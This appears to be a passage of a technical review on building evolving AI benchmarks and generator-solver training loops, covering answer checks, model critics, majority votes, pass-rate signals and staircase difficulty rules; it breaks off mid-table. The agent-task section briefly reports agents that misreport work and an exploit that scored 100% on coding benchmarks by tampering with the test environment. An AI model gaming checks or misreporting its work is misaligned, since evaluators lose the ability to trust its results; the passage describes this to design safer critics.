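Most programming problems have no exact solver, so the answer key is only as good as the reference program. *BenchEvolver* looks for errors in it by comparing three sources of answers:

- the reference program, from which the generator wrote the statement
- a brute-force program, which a model writes from the statement alone and which may be as slow as it likes
- a language model that sees only the statement and works out the outputs of the public examples directly.

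If the reference program, the brute-force program and the language model all agree on the public examples, the instance goes on to the next check. Otherwise, the way they disagree suggests what is wrong. When the brute-force program and the language model agree with each other but not with the reference program, the reference program probably has a bug or solves a different problem from the one described in the statement. When all three differ, the statement is probably ambiguous.

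The brute-force program then runs on the hidden tests. For the XOR version of Copy Arrays, it could try every possible first number and count those that satisfy all the limits. This is simple to write correctly, but the limits go up to a billion and the list can have 100,000 entries, so the program would time out on the largest inputs. *BenchEvolver* attributes a timeout on a large input to the brute-force program's slowness and doesn't count it as a disagreement with the reference program. The check can therefore miss a bug in the reference program that appears only on large inputs. By default, eight of the 18 generated inputs for a programming-contest problem are in the "large" or "stress" categories.

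The test inputs need checking too. The model that writes the test generator also writes the function that decides whether an input obeys the stated limits, and nothing else checks this. If the function accepts an illegal input, the reference program will run on it, and the output will become the official answer.

*BenchEvolver* allows each candidate at most three repairs, to the reference program, the brute-force program or the statement, and then rejects it if the sources still disagree. A limit like this saves money and gives a faulty instance fewer chances to pass. If the check misses a particular fault 10% of the time and the repairs don't fix it, the first check and three rechecks together would let the instance through 34% of the time.

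Comparing two programs' outputs is a more reliable check when their errors are independent. If each program has a bug on one problem in ten, and the bugs are unrelated, both are wrong on only one problem in a hundred, and even then their outputs will usually differ. But if the same model wrote both programs, it may have misread the problem statement the same way each time. Using a different model to write the brute-force program is an easy precaution.

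#### Scientific code

A brute-force program is rarely possible for scientific problems such as fitting the motion of a pendulum. For these problems, *BenchEvolver* checks whether the statement alone contains enough information to reproduce the reference results. A model writes up to three solutions from the statement, and the best one must pass at least half of the tests. If none does, the generator revises the statement and tries again with the same tests, within the same limit on repairs.

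This check finds missing information, such as the units of an input or the order of the returned values. As the paper acknowledges, it does not establish that the science is right, because the model may make the same numerical mistake in the reference program and in its own solutions. The threshold is also so low that an instance can pass with half of its tests wrong. Since a solver has to pass every test, one wrong test is enough to make an instance impossible. But raising the threshold would reject more of the difficult, sound problems that the loop is meant to find, because the check can't distinguish a vague statement from a problem that is too hard for the model.

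After all these checks, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 88.9–98.2% of the accepted scientific problems valid, depending on the generator, which is similar to the result for the programming-contest problems. At the low end, about 11% of the instances are faulty, so if a model passed 80% of the sound instances and failed all the faulty ones, roughly 38% of its failures would come from faulty instances. *BenchEvolver* therefore added human review for LiveCodeBench-Plus, with people checking each evolved problem for correctness and scoring its quality. It also excluded problems with a combined pass rate below 5% because they might be degenerate. This is a reasonable precaution for a published test, although it discards some sound problems at the limit of what models can do.

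### Language models as critics

For word problems, plans and other loosely specified tasks, the critic is often a language model with a checklist, as in part of Zhao and colleagues' critic for planning problems. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, use one for general mathematics. Ordinary code first rejects malformed output, problems without exactly one final answer, and near-copies of the seed. A language model then checks the problem, the proposed solution and whether the two match. The cheaper DeepSeek V3.2 did this during the generator's training, and GPT-5.4 rechecked the problems later used to train the solver. Running code first is sensible because it is free and consistent, and the language model should judge only what code can't.

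A problem can pass such a check and still be easier than its seed. One seed gives two conditions on the angles of a triangle with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, and asks for a third quantity of the same kind. By the law of tangents, the two conditions fix the sides in the ratio 13 : 15 : 14. The generated version adds the condition *a*/13 = *b*/15, which the first two already imply. This makes the problem easier, because the answer, (13 − 15)/(13 + 15) = −1/14, depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Lai and colleagues list it among their challenge examples because a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, failed every attempt at it. A builder who wants harder problems should check that each one is valid and also compare the same solver's results on the problem and its seed.

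When the evidence is hard to see, a language-model critic can also reward work that only looks finished. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, compared a language-model judge with programs that inspect desktop applications directly. The programs agreed more closely with human judgement, especially when success depended on details that screenshots don't show.

### Majority votes

The weakest common check has no separate critic. The solver attempts a question several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the answer key. *R-Zero* (2025), which trains a model without human-written data, uses this check. A "challenger" model writes questions and earns a reward when the solver's answers are inconsistent. The solver then trains on those questions, with its own majority answers as labels.

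Voting amplifies the solver's existing tendency to be right or wrong. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the solver makes nine independent attempts. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, but if that rate falls to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time. The labels become unreliable just when the generator succeeds in writing questions that the solver usually gets wrong. This is especially bad for a benchmark, because a better model that finds the true answer will be marked wrong.

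A vote also can't reveal that a question has no right answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) investigated why R-Zero's training eventually breaks down, using GPT-5.6-Sol to judge the validity of 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of invalid questions grew over the rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol judged only 27.64% of the questions that R-Zero kept for training in the fifth round to be valid. The judge is itself a language model, but even if it rejected a quarter of the valid questions and accepted no invalid ones, the true figure would be only about 37%.

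R-Zero's filter made this worse. To select questions of medium difficulty, it keeps those on which 30–80% of the solver's attempts agree. It may therefore remove an easy, sound question that gets the same answer nine times out of ten, but keep one with a missing condition that splits the attempts five, three and two. Disagreement is evidence of difficulty only after another check has shown that the question is sound.

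Labels do not always get worse over time. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model started from a small set of easy questions with known answers and then labelled harder ones itself. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, even though the selected questions became harder. However, the questions came from an existing dataset, not from a generator rewarded for confusing the solver. The result suggests that a model can gradually extend its labels to harder questions if those questions are sound, but questions written by a generator may not be.

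### Rewarding the generator only for valid problems

Filtering removes faulty problems after the generator has written them. If the generator is also learning from the solver's failures, it is better to remove the incentive to write them, which is the same incentive that led to mazes with no way to the goal. The system of Lai and colleagues, called VHG, makes the generator supply a solution with every problem, and a separate critic checks the pair. The reward is

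R = V × (1 − A),

where *V* is 1 if the critic accepts the pair and 0 if not, and *A* is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. An impossible problem now earns nothing, while a sound problem that the solver gets right 30% of the time earns 0.7.

The main experiment used indefinite integrals, which can be checked almost perfectly. The generator proposes a function and its antiderivative, and a program differentiates the antiderivative and checks that the result matches the function. For example, starting from −1/*x*, the generator produced the integral of (sin(ln|*x*|) − cos(ln|*x*|))/*x*². The antiderivative is −sin(ln|*x*|)/*x*, which takes some ingenuity to find but can be differentiated with two standard rules.

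The generator first learned to write valid problems and then to write hard ones. During the first 50 training steps, the valid share of its output rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, while the solver's pass rate on valid problems rose from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, the valid share was 75.5% and the pass rate had fallen to 17.6%. Without the validity check, much of the early output would have counted as extremely hard, because more than two-thirds of it was invalid.

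A separate critic can also certify problems that no solver gets right. R-Zero needs at least one attempt to support the majority answer, so it discards any question on which the solver never produces a usable answer, and it can't identify a correct answer that none of the attempts reached. In VHG, valid problems with a pass rate of zero made up 4.6% of the candidates in the first round of training and 8.7% in the third. These may be the most valuable problems for testing a strong model, and they most need an independent check.

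The generator's incentive to write valid problems depends on the critic's accuracy. If a language-model critic accepts 20% of impossible problems, an impossible problem earns an average reward of 0.2, which is more than a sound problem that the solver gets right 90% of the time. Training on this reward may also lead the generator to produce more of the kinds of fault that the critic always misses. The critic's accuracy on ordinary faulty problems, measured before training, can therefore overstate its accuracy during training, so someone should keep checking fresh samples as the generator changes.

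### Checks for agent tasks

When an agent cancels a booking, edits a spreadsheet or repairs a program, there is often no single correct answer to compare its work with, so the critic has to work out from the result whether the agent did the task correctly. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a critic for each task before anyone attempted it. The coding agent gets a list of the evidence the critic will have, such as the database before and after the attempt, and nine general rules for writing checks, but no reference solution. One rule is to test outcomes and not details that the task leaves open. For some tasks, the coding agent can also look up requirements that the task doesn't state, such as asking a customer for confirmation before making a refund.

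If the final state can answer a question, it overrides the agent's own account, since an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. When no evidence could show whether the agent met a requirement, the critic must list that requirement as unchecked rather than invent a test that could fail correct work.

Veritas then tests each critic. If the critic crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the starting state before any work, the coding agent gets one chance to rewrite it. This test catches a critic that accepts everything, but it can't show that a critic accepts correct work, because no correct attempt is available yet.

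To measure how good these critics are, Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of benchmarks' official critics, which they first had to check. They used five tests, not all of which apply to every benchmark:

1. The official critic accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of a set of attempts and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one of its checks, at least one attempt gets a different verdict, which shows that the check does something.
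4. A person examines every verdict that contradicts what the attempt was built to show.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

Anyone building a loop can run the same tests on any critic. The attempts need not come from a model, since the builder can easily make wrong ones by leaving the work undone, removing a line from a correct program or damaging one output file.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Veritas reached 0.79 on a customer-service benchmark and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench and 0.55 on a set of scientific tasks. The two lower figures are a better guide to performance on new tasks, because the researchers used the other two benchmarks while designing the system. If half of all attempts are correct and the critic passes half, a kappa of 0.47 means it gives the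 wrong verdict on about a quarter of them. The seven other systems they tested with the same language model all did worse on these four benchmarks.

When the systems produced a working critic, most of its mistakes were rejections of correct work. In a loop, this is the more harmful mistake because each wrong rejection makes an instance look harder than it is. Model-written critics therefore need testing on correct attempts that differ from the reference solution, as well as on wrong ones.

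Wei and colleagues repair their critics by running them on real attempts. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, and for each application a program reads the relevant state from databases, saved files or the application's own interfaces. Before using the program, they have a strong agent attempt about 15 fairly easy tasks and save the final state of each. The program and a language model then judge every requirement separately. If they disagree, the system decides whether the program was wrong. If it was, the system corrects the program and reruns it on the same saved state. The system may not change the task or the expected result to resolve the disagreement.

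Easy tasks suit this purpose because a strong agent is expected to pass them, so a failure is more likely to come from the critic. This is an application of the faulty-instance formula. However, the method finds only errors on which the program and the language model disagree, and it relies on the language model, which is less accurate overall than the program. Small errors also add up. Each task has about seven checks, and if each check were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 7% of tasks would contain at least one wrong check.

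The agent must also be unable to interfere with the critic. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official critics ran their tests inside an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted the output as correct. The critic should therefore run from a clean copy outside the agent's control.

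### The order of the checks

The following order puts the cheap checks first and keeps the solver's failures out of the decision about validity.

1. **Remove malformed and duplicate instances with ordinary code.** Valid instances can still be repeats. Of 249 valid integrals that Lai and colleagues examined at the end of the first round, only 102 were distinct.
2. **Test the critic.** It should accept the reference solution and at least one correct alternative, and reject an empty attempt and a nearly correct one.
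3. **Confirm the answer with the strongest check available.** This means an exact solver if there is one, then an independently written program, then a language model from a different developer than the generator. Majority votes are too weak to use alone. Allow a fixed number of repairs and then discard the instance.
4. **Measure difficulty.** Only instances that have passed the first three steps should go to the solver, and only their results should guide the generator.
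5. **Audit the failures heavily and the passes lightly.** People should examine every instance that all the solvers fail, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the rest.
6. **Report the error rate of the instances that remain,** with the number that people checked and how they chose them.

OpenAI's second audit is a useful model for the fifth step. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, the company had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the prompts, tests and failed attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then ran tests and read the surrounding code for each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion before they saw the automatic analysis. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken,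 and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks overall were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit also shows why passing attempts need some attention. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that let incomplete work through, while the agents found this in only 4.1%. Auditing only failures would miss many of these faults, because attempts on these tasks often pass.

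If reviewers check some groups of instances more thoroughly than others, the reported error rate has to correct for the difference. Suppose a loop produces 300 instances, 60 of which every solver fails. Reviewers check all 60 and find 15 faulty, then check 40 of the other 240 and find one. The raw rate is 16 out of 100, but one fault in 40 suggests about six in the full 240, so the best estimate is 21 out of 300, or 7%. One fault in 40 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 13% among the 240, so the overall rate could be as high as 16%. If the reviewers then remove the 16 faulty instances they found, about five of the remaining 284 are probably still faulty, so the error rate published with the scores should be about 2%.

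## Choosing the feedback signal and the escalation rule

For instances that pass the validity checks, the loop's builder has to choose a measurement and an escalation rule, which turns that measurement into the difficulty of the next instance. The measurement can be a single pass or fail, a pass rate, or a substitute that takes less compute than running the solver.

### What the signals tell and what they cost

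| Signal | What it measures | Cost per instance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail | whether one attempt succeeded | one attempt | very noisy |
| Pass rate over *k* attempts | how often the solver succeeds | *k* attempts | still coarse when *k* is small |
| Partial credit | how much of the answer is right | one attempt and a more detailed critic | may measure a different skill |
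| Pooled pass rate of a panel | difficulty for several models | at least one attempt per model | hides which model failed |
| Exact-solver effort | how long a conventional program had to search | seconds to an hour of computing | models may find other things hard |
| Learned predictor | an estimate of the pass rate | almost nothing, after an initial batch of attempts | often wrong about a single instance |

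If the solver's true pass rate is *p*, the rate measured over *k* independent attempts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four attempts, 18 with eight, and five with 100.

The best way to divide solver attempts among problems depends on what the loop is choosing. *BenchEvolver* accepts or rejects individual problems, so it needs several attempts at each one. A loop that adjusts a generator's settings needs the solver's average pass rate at each setting, so it should try many instances once each. Suppose the solver always passes half the instances at some setting and always fails the rest. One attempt at each of 100 instances gives a standard error of five percentage points, but four attempts at each of 25 instances gives ten, because repeated attempts at the same instance always give the same result.

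Partial credit gets more information out of each attempt, but it can change what the loop measures. Pati and colleagues report how often each model correctly decides whether a solution exists, and how often its full answer passes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks second of twelve models at deciding whether a solution exists, with 76.3%, but tenth on full answers, with 24.9%. Llama 3.3 70B beats Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a solution exists, although Opus gives five times as many fully correct answers. A loop that gave credit for that decision alone would raise the difficulty for models that can't produce a correct full answer.

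Using a panel of solvers makes the signal less dependent on one model's quirks, but a pooled pass rate can hide the differences between models that a test builder most wants to measure. The pooled rate is 50% when two models each pass half the time, and also when one always passes and the other always fails. Only the second case separates the models, so the loop should store each model's results.

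The rule for combining a panel's results also affects how many easy instances are admitted. Pati and colleagues admit an instance to their main release if at least one of six frontier models fails it. If each of the six passes easy instances 90% of the time and their failures are independent, this rule would admit 47% of those instances. Requiring at least two failures would cut that to 11%. Real models tend to fail on the same instances, so 47% is an overestimate.

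Panels are also expensive. In Pati and colleagues' billing data, one attempt without tools cost half a cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 43 cents with Claude Opus 4.7. One attempt by each of the six frontier models cost about a dollar per instance, so eight attempts each would cost about eight dollars. Candidates that the loop rejects cost the same to test.

### Failures with other causes than difficulty

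A failed attempt is evidence of difficulty only if the solver had a fair chance. Pati and colleagues sorted the failures on their main release by cause. Without tools, 163 of Kimi K2.6's 211 failures and 128 of Claude Opus 4.7's 189 were answers that hit a length limit. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 159 failures, 56 were answers that the critic could not parse.

The length limit was nominally 16,384 tokens for every model, but Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 52,000 tokens per answer and failed for length only once, so the limit apparently did not apply equally. Qwen's lead over Opus, 47.4% to 42.6%, may therefore be due more to the limit than to ability.

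The models' reasoning budgets also differed. Several models ran at their highest reasoning setting, while Opus had 8,000 tokens for reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no separate reasoning. Sonnet scored 18.5% without tools and 70.5% when it could run Python code, including general-purpose exact solvers. Pati and colleagues suggest that the tools did the computing that Sonnet would otherwise have done by reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running Sonnet with a reasoning budget.

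Tools raised the average score of the six frontier models by 28 points and changed the ranking of all twelve. Opus rose from fifth place to second, and Grok 4.20 fell from second to fifth. A loop guided by attempts without tools could therefore stop making problems harder when the same models can still solve most of them with tools.

Even with tools, the score depends heavily on how often the model may use them. Each model had up to eight rounds of tool calls. Pati and colleagues then replayed the logs and counted a success only if the accepted answer had come within a smaller number of rounds:

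| Model | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.0% | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.4% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1% | 33.7% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4.9% | 28.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |

Cutting the number of rounds from eight to four lowers scores by up to 37 points. The replay probably overstates the loss, because the models were not told how many rounds they had, and a model told it had four might have explored less and answered sooner. Most scores were still rising steeply between four and eight rounds, so even the eight-round scores probably understate what the models can do.

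Small scoring rules can matter just as much. GPT-5.5 often finished without calling the function that submits an answer. The evaluation software then took the answer from the model's last message, and 67 of these 88 answers were right. If the software had marked all 88 wrong, GPT-5.5 would have come third instead of first.

A loop should record why each attempt failed. Before the escalation rule uses the results, the loop should rerun truncated attempts with a higher length limit and fix the format for unparseable ones. Dropping truncated attempts would make harder problems look easier than they are, because harder problems tend to need longer answers. If a limit is part of the skill being tested, such as using tools sparingly, the builder should keep it fixed and report it with the score.

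### The effort of an exact solver

An exact solver can measure a problem's difficulty without a model attempting it. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write hard mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimization problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. One example is deciding which warehouses to open to supply all customers at the lowest cost.

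An exact solver typically starts with an easier version of such a problem, in which a warehouse can be 40% open. It then adds constraints, called cuts, that exclude some of the fractional answers. Finally, it splits the problem into cases, called nodes, until it can prove that one answer is the best. The generator's reward for hardness combines the number of nodes, *N*, with the gap that remains after the cuts between the easier version's answer and the true one:

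hardness = 0.75 × (log *N* / log 5000) + 0.25 × (scaled gap),

where both terms have a maximum of 1 before weighting. An instance that takes one node gets nothing for the first term, and one that takes about 71 nodes gets half of the available credit.

A generator could raise this score without making the problem harder in an interesting way, for example by making it larger or writing needlessly loose constraints. Singla and colleagues therefore give no reward for invalid instances, add a reward for staying near the requested size, and measure effort only after the cuts, which repair many loose constraints. If effort is measured before the cuts, the difficulty can be specific to one exact solver. They trained one model this way, measuring effort with the exact solver HiGHS. HiGHS could solve at most 6% of the resulting instances without splitting them into cases, but two other exact solvers,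 SCIP and Gurobi, could do this for between a third and over half.

The final method used SCIP. For warehouse problems, it raised the median node count to between 1.7 and 5 times the untrained model's, depending on problem size. The trained model's instances also needed more nodes under HiGHS and Gurobi, except for the smallest warehouse problems under Gurobi, where the median instance from every model needed no search. A loop that uses this signal should make the same check with at least one exact solver that did not guide the generator.

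Exact-solver effort has the great advantage of a fixed scale. A count of 500 nodes will indicate the same difficulty next year if the exact solver's version and settings stay the same, whereas the difficulty implied by a 50% pass rate depends on which solver is being tested. But Singla and colleagues wrote their instances to test exact solvers, and quite different things may be hard for a language model.

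In the main release by Pati and colleagues, exact-solver time was a poor predictor of the models' average accuracy. The correlation between the logarithm of solver time and accuracy was only −0.15 without tools and −0.14 with them, so solver time explained about 2% of the variation in accuracy. One likely reason is that a model can use a shortcut that a general search lacks, such as the simple recipe for placing *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that none attacks another. Conversely, an exact solver can instantly finish a problem that takes a model many pages of error-prone bookkeeping.

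Exact-solver time was a better guide to large changes in difficulty. The median rose from 0.2 seconds on the easy release to 2.5 seconds on the main one, and scores fell, as described earlier, though the filter caused part of that drop. Exact-solver time is therefore useful for discarding trivial instances and choosing a rough range of settings, but models have to attempt the instances in that range to show which ones they find hard.

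### Predicting the pass rate

When each attempt is slow, most of the loop's time goes into running the solver. One attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes, and a pass rate needs several. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replace most of these runs with a prediction. Their method, PROPEL, trains a generator to write tasks that a particular solver passes sometimes but not usually:

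1. An untrained generator writes a large pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one eight times. A task counts as suitable if one, two or three attempts succeed.
2. A frozen copy of the generator reads each task, and the researchers record some of the numbers inside its network. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the task is suitable.
3. The generator learns by reinforcement, with the probe's score as its reward and a fixed penalty for invalid tasks. The solver does not run at all during this stage.
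4. The solver attempts a fresh sample of the trained generator's tasks, to measure how many are really suitable.

In one experiment, the solver saw five input-output examples of a function and a hint, and had to write a program that gave the right outputs for five hidden inputs. PROPEL raised the share of suitable tasks from 10.1% to 20.0%, using about 22,600 solver attempts to train the probe. Training with the real solver in the loop used about 53,700 attempts and reached only 14.0%. For software bugs in code repositories new to the generator, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, with three attempts per task and a slightly wider definition of suitable.

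Surprisingly, the prediction worked better than the real measurement, possibly because the probe gives each task a graded score, while the solver gives a yes or no that is usually no. The comparison covers only 30 training steps, and Wolf and colleagues report no repeated runs of the alternative, so it supports the claim that PROPEL uses less compute more strongly than the claim that it is more accurate.

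The probes were weak. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on suitable and unsuitable tasks, was between 0.59 and 0.66, and guessing gives 0.5. This can be enough to train a generator over thousands of tasks, but not to judge a single task. Suppose a builder uses a probe that is right 62% of the time on both kinds of task, and 10% of candidates are suitable. Only 15% of the tasks it approves will be suitable. The solver would have to test about six and a half candidates per usable task, instead of ten without the probe, and the builder would lose 38% of the suitable tasks.

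The generator also learned to write the kinds of task that the probe scored highly. After training, about 74% of its programming tasks were about sorting and ordering, up from 32% before. Training on the lower of two probes' scores reduced this only to 69%, and the share of suitable tasks fell to 17.3%. Wolf and colleagues trained a separate probe for each solver. A loop that escalates difficulty would also need new solver attempts from time to time, because its instances move away from those the probe was trained on. A probe can be used to choose which candidates the solver attempts, but the reported difficulty should always come from actual attempts.

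### Staircase rules

Hearing researchers have long had to find the level at which a person succeeds a given share of the time. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes the standard solution. In the simplest version, a staircase, the sound gets one step quieter whenever the listener hears it and one step louder whenever they don't. A generator-solver loop can apply the same rule by making problems one level harder after each pass and one level easier after each failure. The next problem is more likely to be harder when the pass rate is above 50% and easier when it is below, so the difficulty settles around the level where the solver passes half the time.

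Many loops raise the difficulty after each pass, stop at the first failure, and take the last level reached as the result. Levitt describes nearly the same procedure, called the "method of limits", and criticises it because most of its observations are far from the point of interest and its estimate can be biased.

A five-level ladder illustrates the problem. The run that only goes up starts at level 1. The staircase runs for a long time and stays at its current level whenever a step would take it past the top or bottom.

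| Level | Pass rate | Chance that a run that only goes up ends here | Share of the staircase's attempts made here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 85% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 70% | 24% | 26% |
| 4 | 50% | 28% | 37% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 26% |

The solver has a 50% chance of passing level 4, but the run that only goes up ends before reaching that level with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.435. In another 8% of cases, it passes all five levels. A single unlucky failure at an easy level ends the run and fixes its result, while the staircase comes back up after such a failure.

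Smaller steps make this bias worse because the run has more chances to fail on the way up. If the builder inserts three levels between the first four, with pass rates of 90%, 77.5% and 60%, the chance of stopping before the 50% point rises from 43% to 76%, although neither the model nor the problems have changed. Making five attempts instead of one at each of the original levels, and stopping when fewer than three succeed, reduces the chance from 43% to 19%.

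Levitt recommends running a staircase until it has changed direction at least six or eight times, then averaging the levels at which these reversals occur to estimate the result. Suppose the attempts are at levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 5. The reversals are at levels 4, 3, 5, 3, 5 and 4, so the estimate is level 4.

#### Settling at other pass rates

A rule that raises the level only after two passes in a row and lowers it after any failure settles where *p*² = 0.5, a pass rate of 70.7%. Requiring three passes in a row gives 79.4%, and requiring four gives 84.1%. On the ladder above, the two-pass rule would settle around level 3.

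Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, reaches any chosen pass rate by making the upward and downward steps different sizes. The rule settles where

(step up after a pass) × *p* = (step down after a failure) × (1 − *p*).

To target a pass rate of 75%, the loop goes up one level after a pass and down three after a failure. For 25%, it goes up three after a pass and down one after a failure. In simulations, Kaernbach found that this method needed about 10% fewer trials than the rule that requires two passes in a row before going up, for the same precision. The gain is small, but the method is simpler, and the builder can choose the target freely.

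The target pass rate has to be well above the score for guessing. If a solver can pass half the instances by guessing yes or no, its pass rate never falls below 50%, and a simple staircase raises the difficulty indefinitely.

Failures unrelated to difficulty also shift the result. Suppose that at every level, 20% of attempts fail because of their format. The staircase then settles where 0.8*p* = 0.5, so the solver's real pass rate *p* is 62.5% there. That point lies between levels 3 and 4 on the ladder above, and the solver looks weaker than it is.

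#### Conditions and step size

The only assumption Levitt considers essential is that the pass rate changes in one direction as the level rises. Loops do not always meet it, so the builder should compare pass rates at neighbouring levels before running the staircase. Otherwise, the staircase may get stuck below one unusually hard level even if the solver could pass the levels above it.

The staircase method suits models better than people in some ways, because a fixed model that starts each attempt afresh can't get tired or guess what is coming, as people can. But repeated attempts at one instance can give nearly identical answers, so each step should use a new instance. The staircase can also follow gradual changes in ability, which is useful if the provider updates the model during the test.

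If little is known about the solver, Levitt advises starting with large steps and reducing them later. A first step twice the best size reduces the method's efficiency by about 25%, but a first step half the best size eliminates nearly all of it, because the staircase's attempts are used up getting to the right region.

### Searching many settings at once

A staircase needs a single ladder of levels, but most generators have many settings that interact. Dsouza and colleagues let a language model choose all of them together. Their method, BeTaL, repeats the following steps:

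1. The designer model receives a description of the task, the settings it may change and the allowed range of each, and a target accuracy for the solver. It proposes a value for every setting.
2. A program checks that the values are allowed. If not, the designer tries again, and as a last resort the program moves the values into range.
3. The generator produces a small set of instances with known answers, and the solver attempts them.
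4. The program calculates the gap between the solver's accuracy and the target. It adds the settings and the accuracy to a summary, which the designer sees in the next round.

After ten rounds, BeTaL returns the settings that had the smallest gap, which need not be the last ones.

The experiments used three kinds of task. In the first, the solver had to find a series of arithmetic operations that turns one number into another. In the second, it had to give the positions and directions of particles on a board after a series of moves and rotations. The third involved airline bookings and was based on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The solver was o4-mini, and the target accuracies were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. After each search, the researchers generated a fresh set of instances with the chosen settings and measured the gap again. The table gives the gaps on the fresh sets in percentage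 points, averaged over the four targets.

| Method | Arithmetic | Board | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search that reuses good settings | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| Best of several GPT-5 proposals, tested on the solver | 11.7 | 30.3 | 20.8 |
| Best of several GPT-5 proposals, chosen by a predictor | 22.2 | 31.2 | 16.7 |
| BeTaL with GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| BeTaL with Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
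| BeTaL with Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

Dsouza and colleagues summarise their results as average gaps of 5.3% to 13.2%, a two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines. These match the gaps with GPT-5 as the designer. The improvement over the random search is smaller, since its gap was only about one and a half times GPT-5's on each task. The estimates are also uncertain, because the researchers repeated each experiment only three times. For GPT-5 on the board task, the gap is 5.3 ± 12.8 points (95% interval). BeTaL beat the random search in all nine combinations of designer and task, so it probably has a real advantage, but the size of that advantage is unclear.

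The evidence for giving the designer feedback is stronger. When GPT-5 proposed settings once, without seeing results, its average gap was 28.3 points for arithmetic and 45.3 for the board, both worse than random settings. Like GPT-4o mini in the earlier experiment, GPT-5 judged difficulty poorly in advance, but it could use measurements to correct its guesses.

#### Why the gap grows on fresh instances

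With GPT-5 as the designer, the average gap grew from 5.8 points during the search to 9.0 on fresh instances for arithmetic, from 0.4 to 5.3 for the board, and from 5.3 to 13.2 for the airline. Some growth is expected because BeTaL picks the best of ten noisy measurements, and the best is usually partly lucky. The arithmetic search used only ten instances per round, so the measured accuracy could only be a multiple of 10% and could never exactly match a target of 25% or 75%. The airline search used 30 instances per round and the board search used 250.

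The final measurement is noisy too. The fresh airline sets had 50 instances each, and at that size even perfect settings would show an average gap of nearly five points. A builder can reduce the noise in choosing settings, with little extra testing, by retesting the best three or four on new instances before making the choice.

#### Targets out of reach

Some targets may be impossible to reach with the available settings. On the board and airline tasks, the gaps were largest at the 90% target, probably because even the easiest settings were too hard for o4-mini. On the arithmetic task, they were largest at 25% because many of the problems have trivial solutions. For example, the subtraction operation subtracts a number from itself, so it always gives zero.

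The choice of settings matters as much as the search. Claude Opus 4.1 invented its own list of settings for the airline task, such as how cooperative the customer is. With that list, BeTaL's best results were within two points of the 25% and 50% targets, but it missed the two easier targets by as much as 24.4 points, compared with 15.6 for the list written by people.

#### Transfer to other models

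Dsouza and colleagues also gave the finished tests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the airline task, these models scored about the same as o4-mini. On the other two tasks, their scores were further from the targets than o4-mini's, though the tests designed to be harder generally remained harder. The order of difficulty therefore seems to transfer better than the pass rate. The paper concludes that the tests measure "fundamental cognitive capabilities", but three models of similar age are too few to support such a broad claim.

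### Which pass rate to aim for

Loops built for training usually reward the generator for problems that the solver solves some of the time. Among the examples that Singla and colleagues list, Absolute Zero rewards programming tasks that its model solves only sometimes, and STP rewards mathematical conjectures that its prover proves only occasionally. The simplest reward of this kind is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's pass rate. It is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0% or 100%.

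The reason lies in how the solver learns. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the solver makes several attempts at one instance, and each attempt gets the score

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If all attempts pass or all fail, every score is zero and the solver learns nothing from the instance. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, two attempts give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so this reward favours instances on which attempts differ most often.

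| Pass rate | Reward for failure, 1 − *p* | Reward for a middling rate, *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that eight attempts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% |
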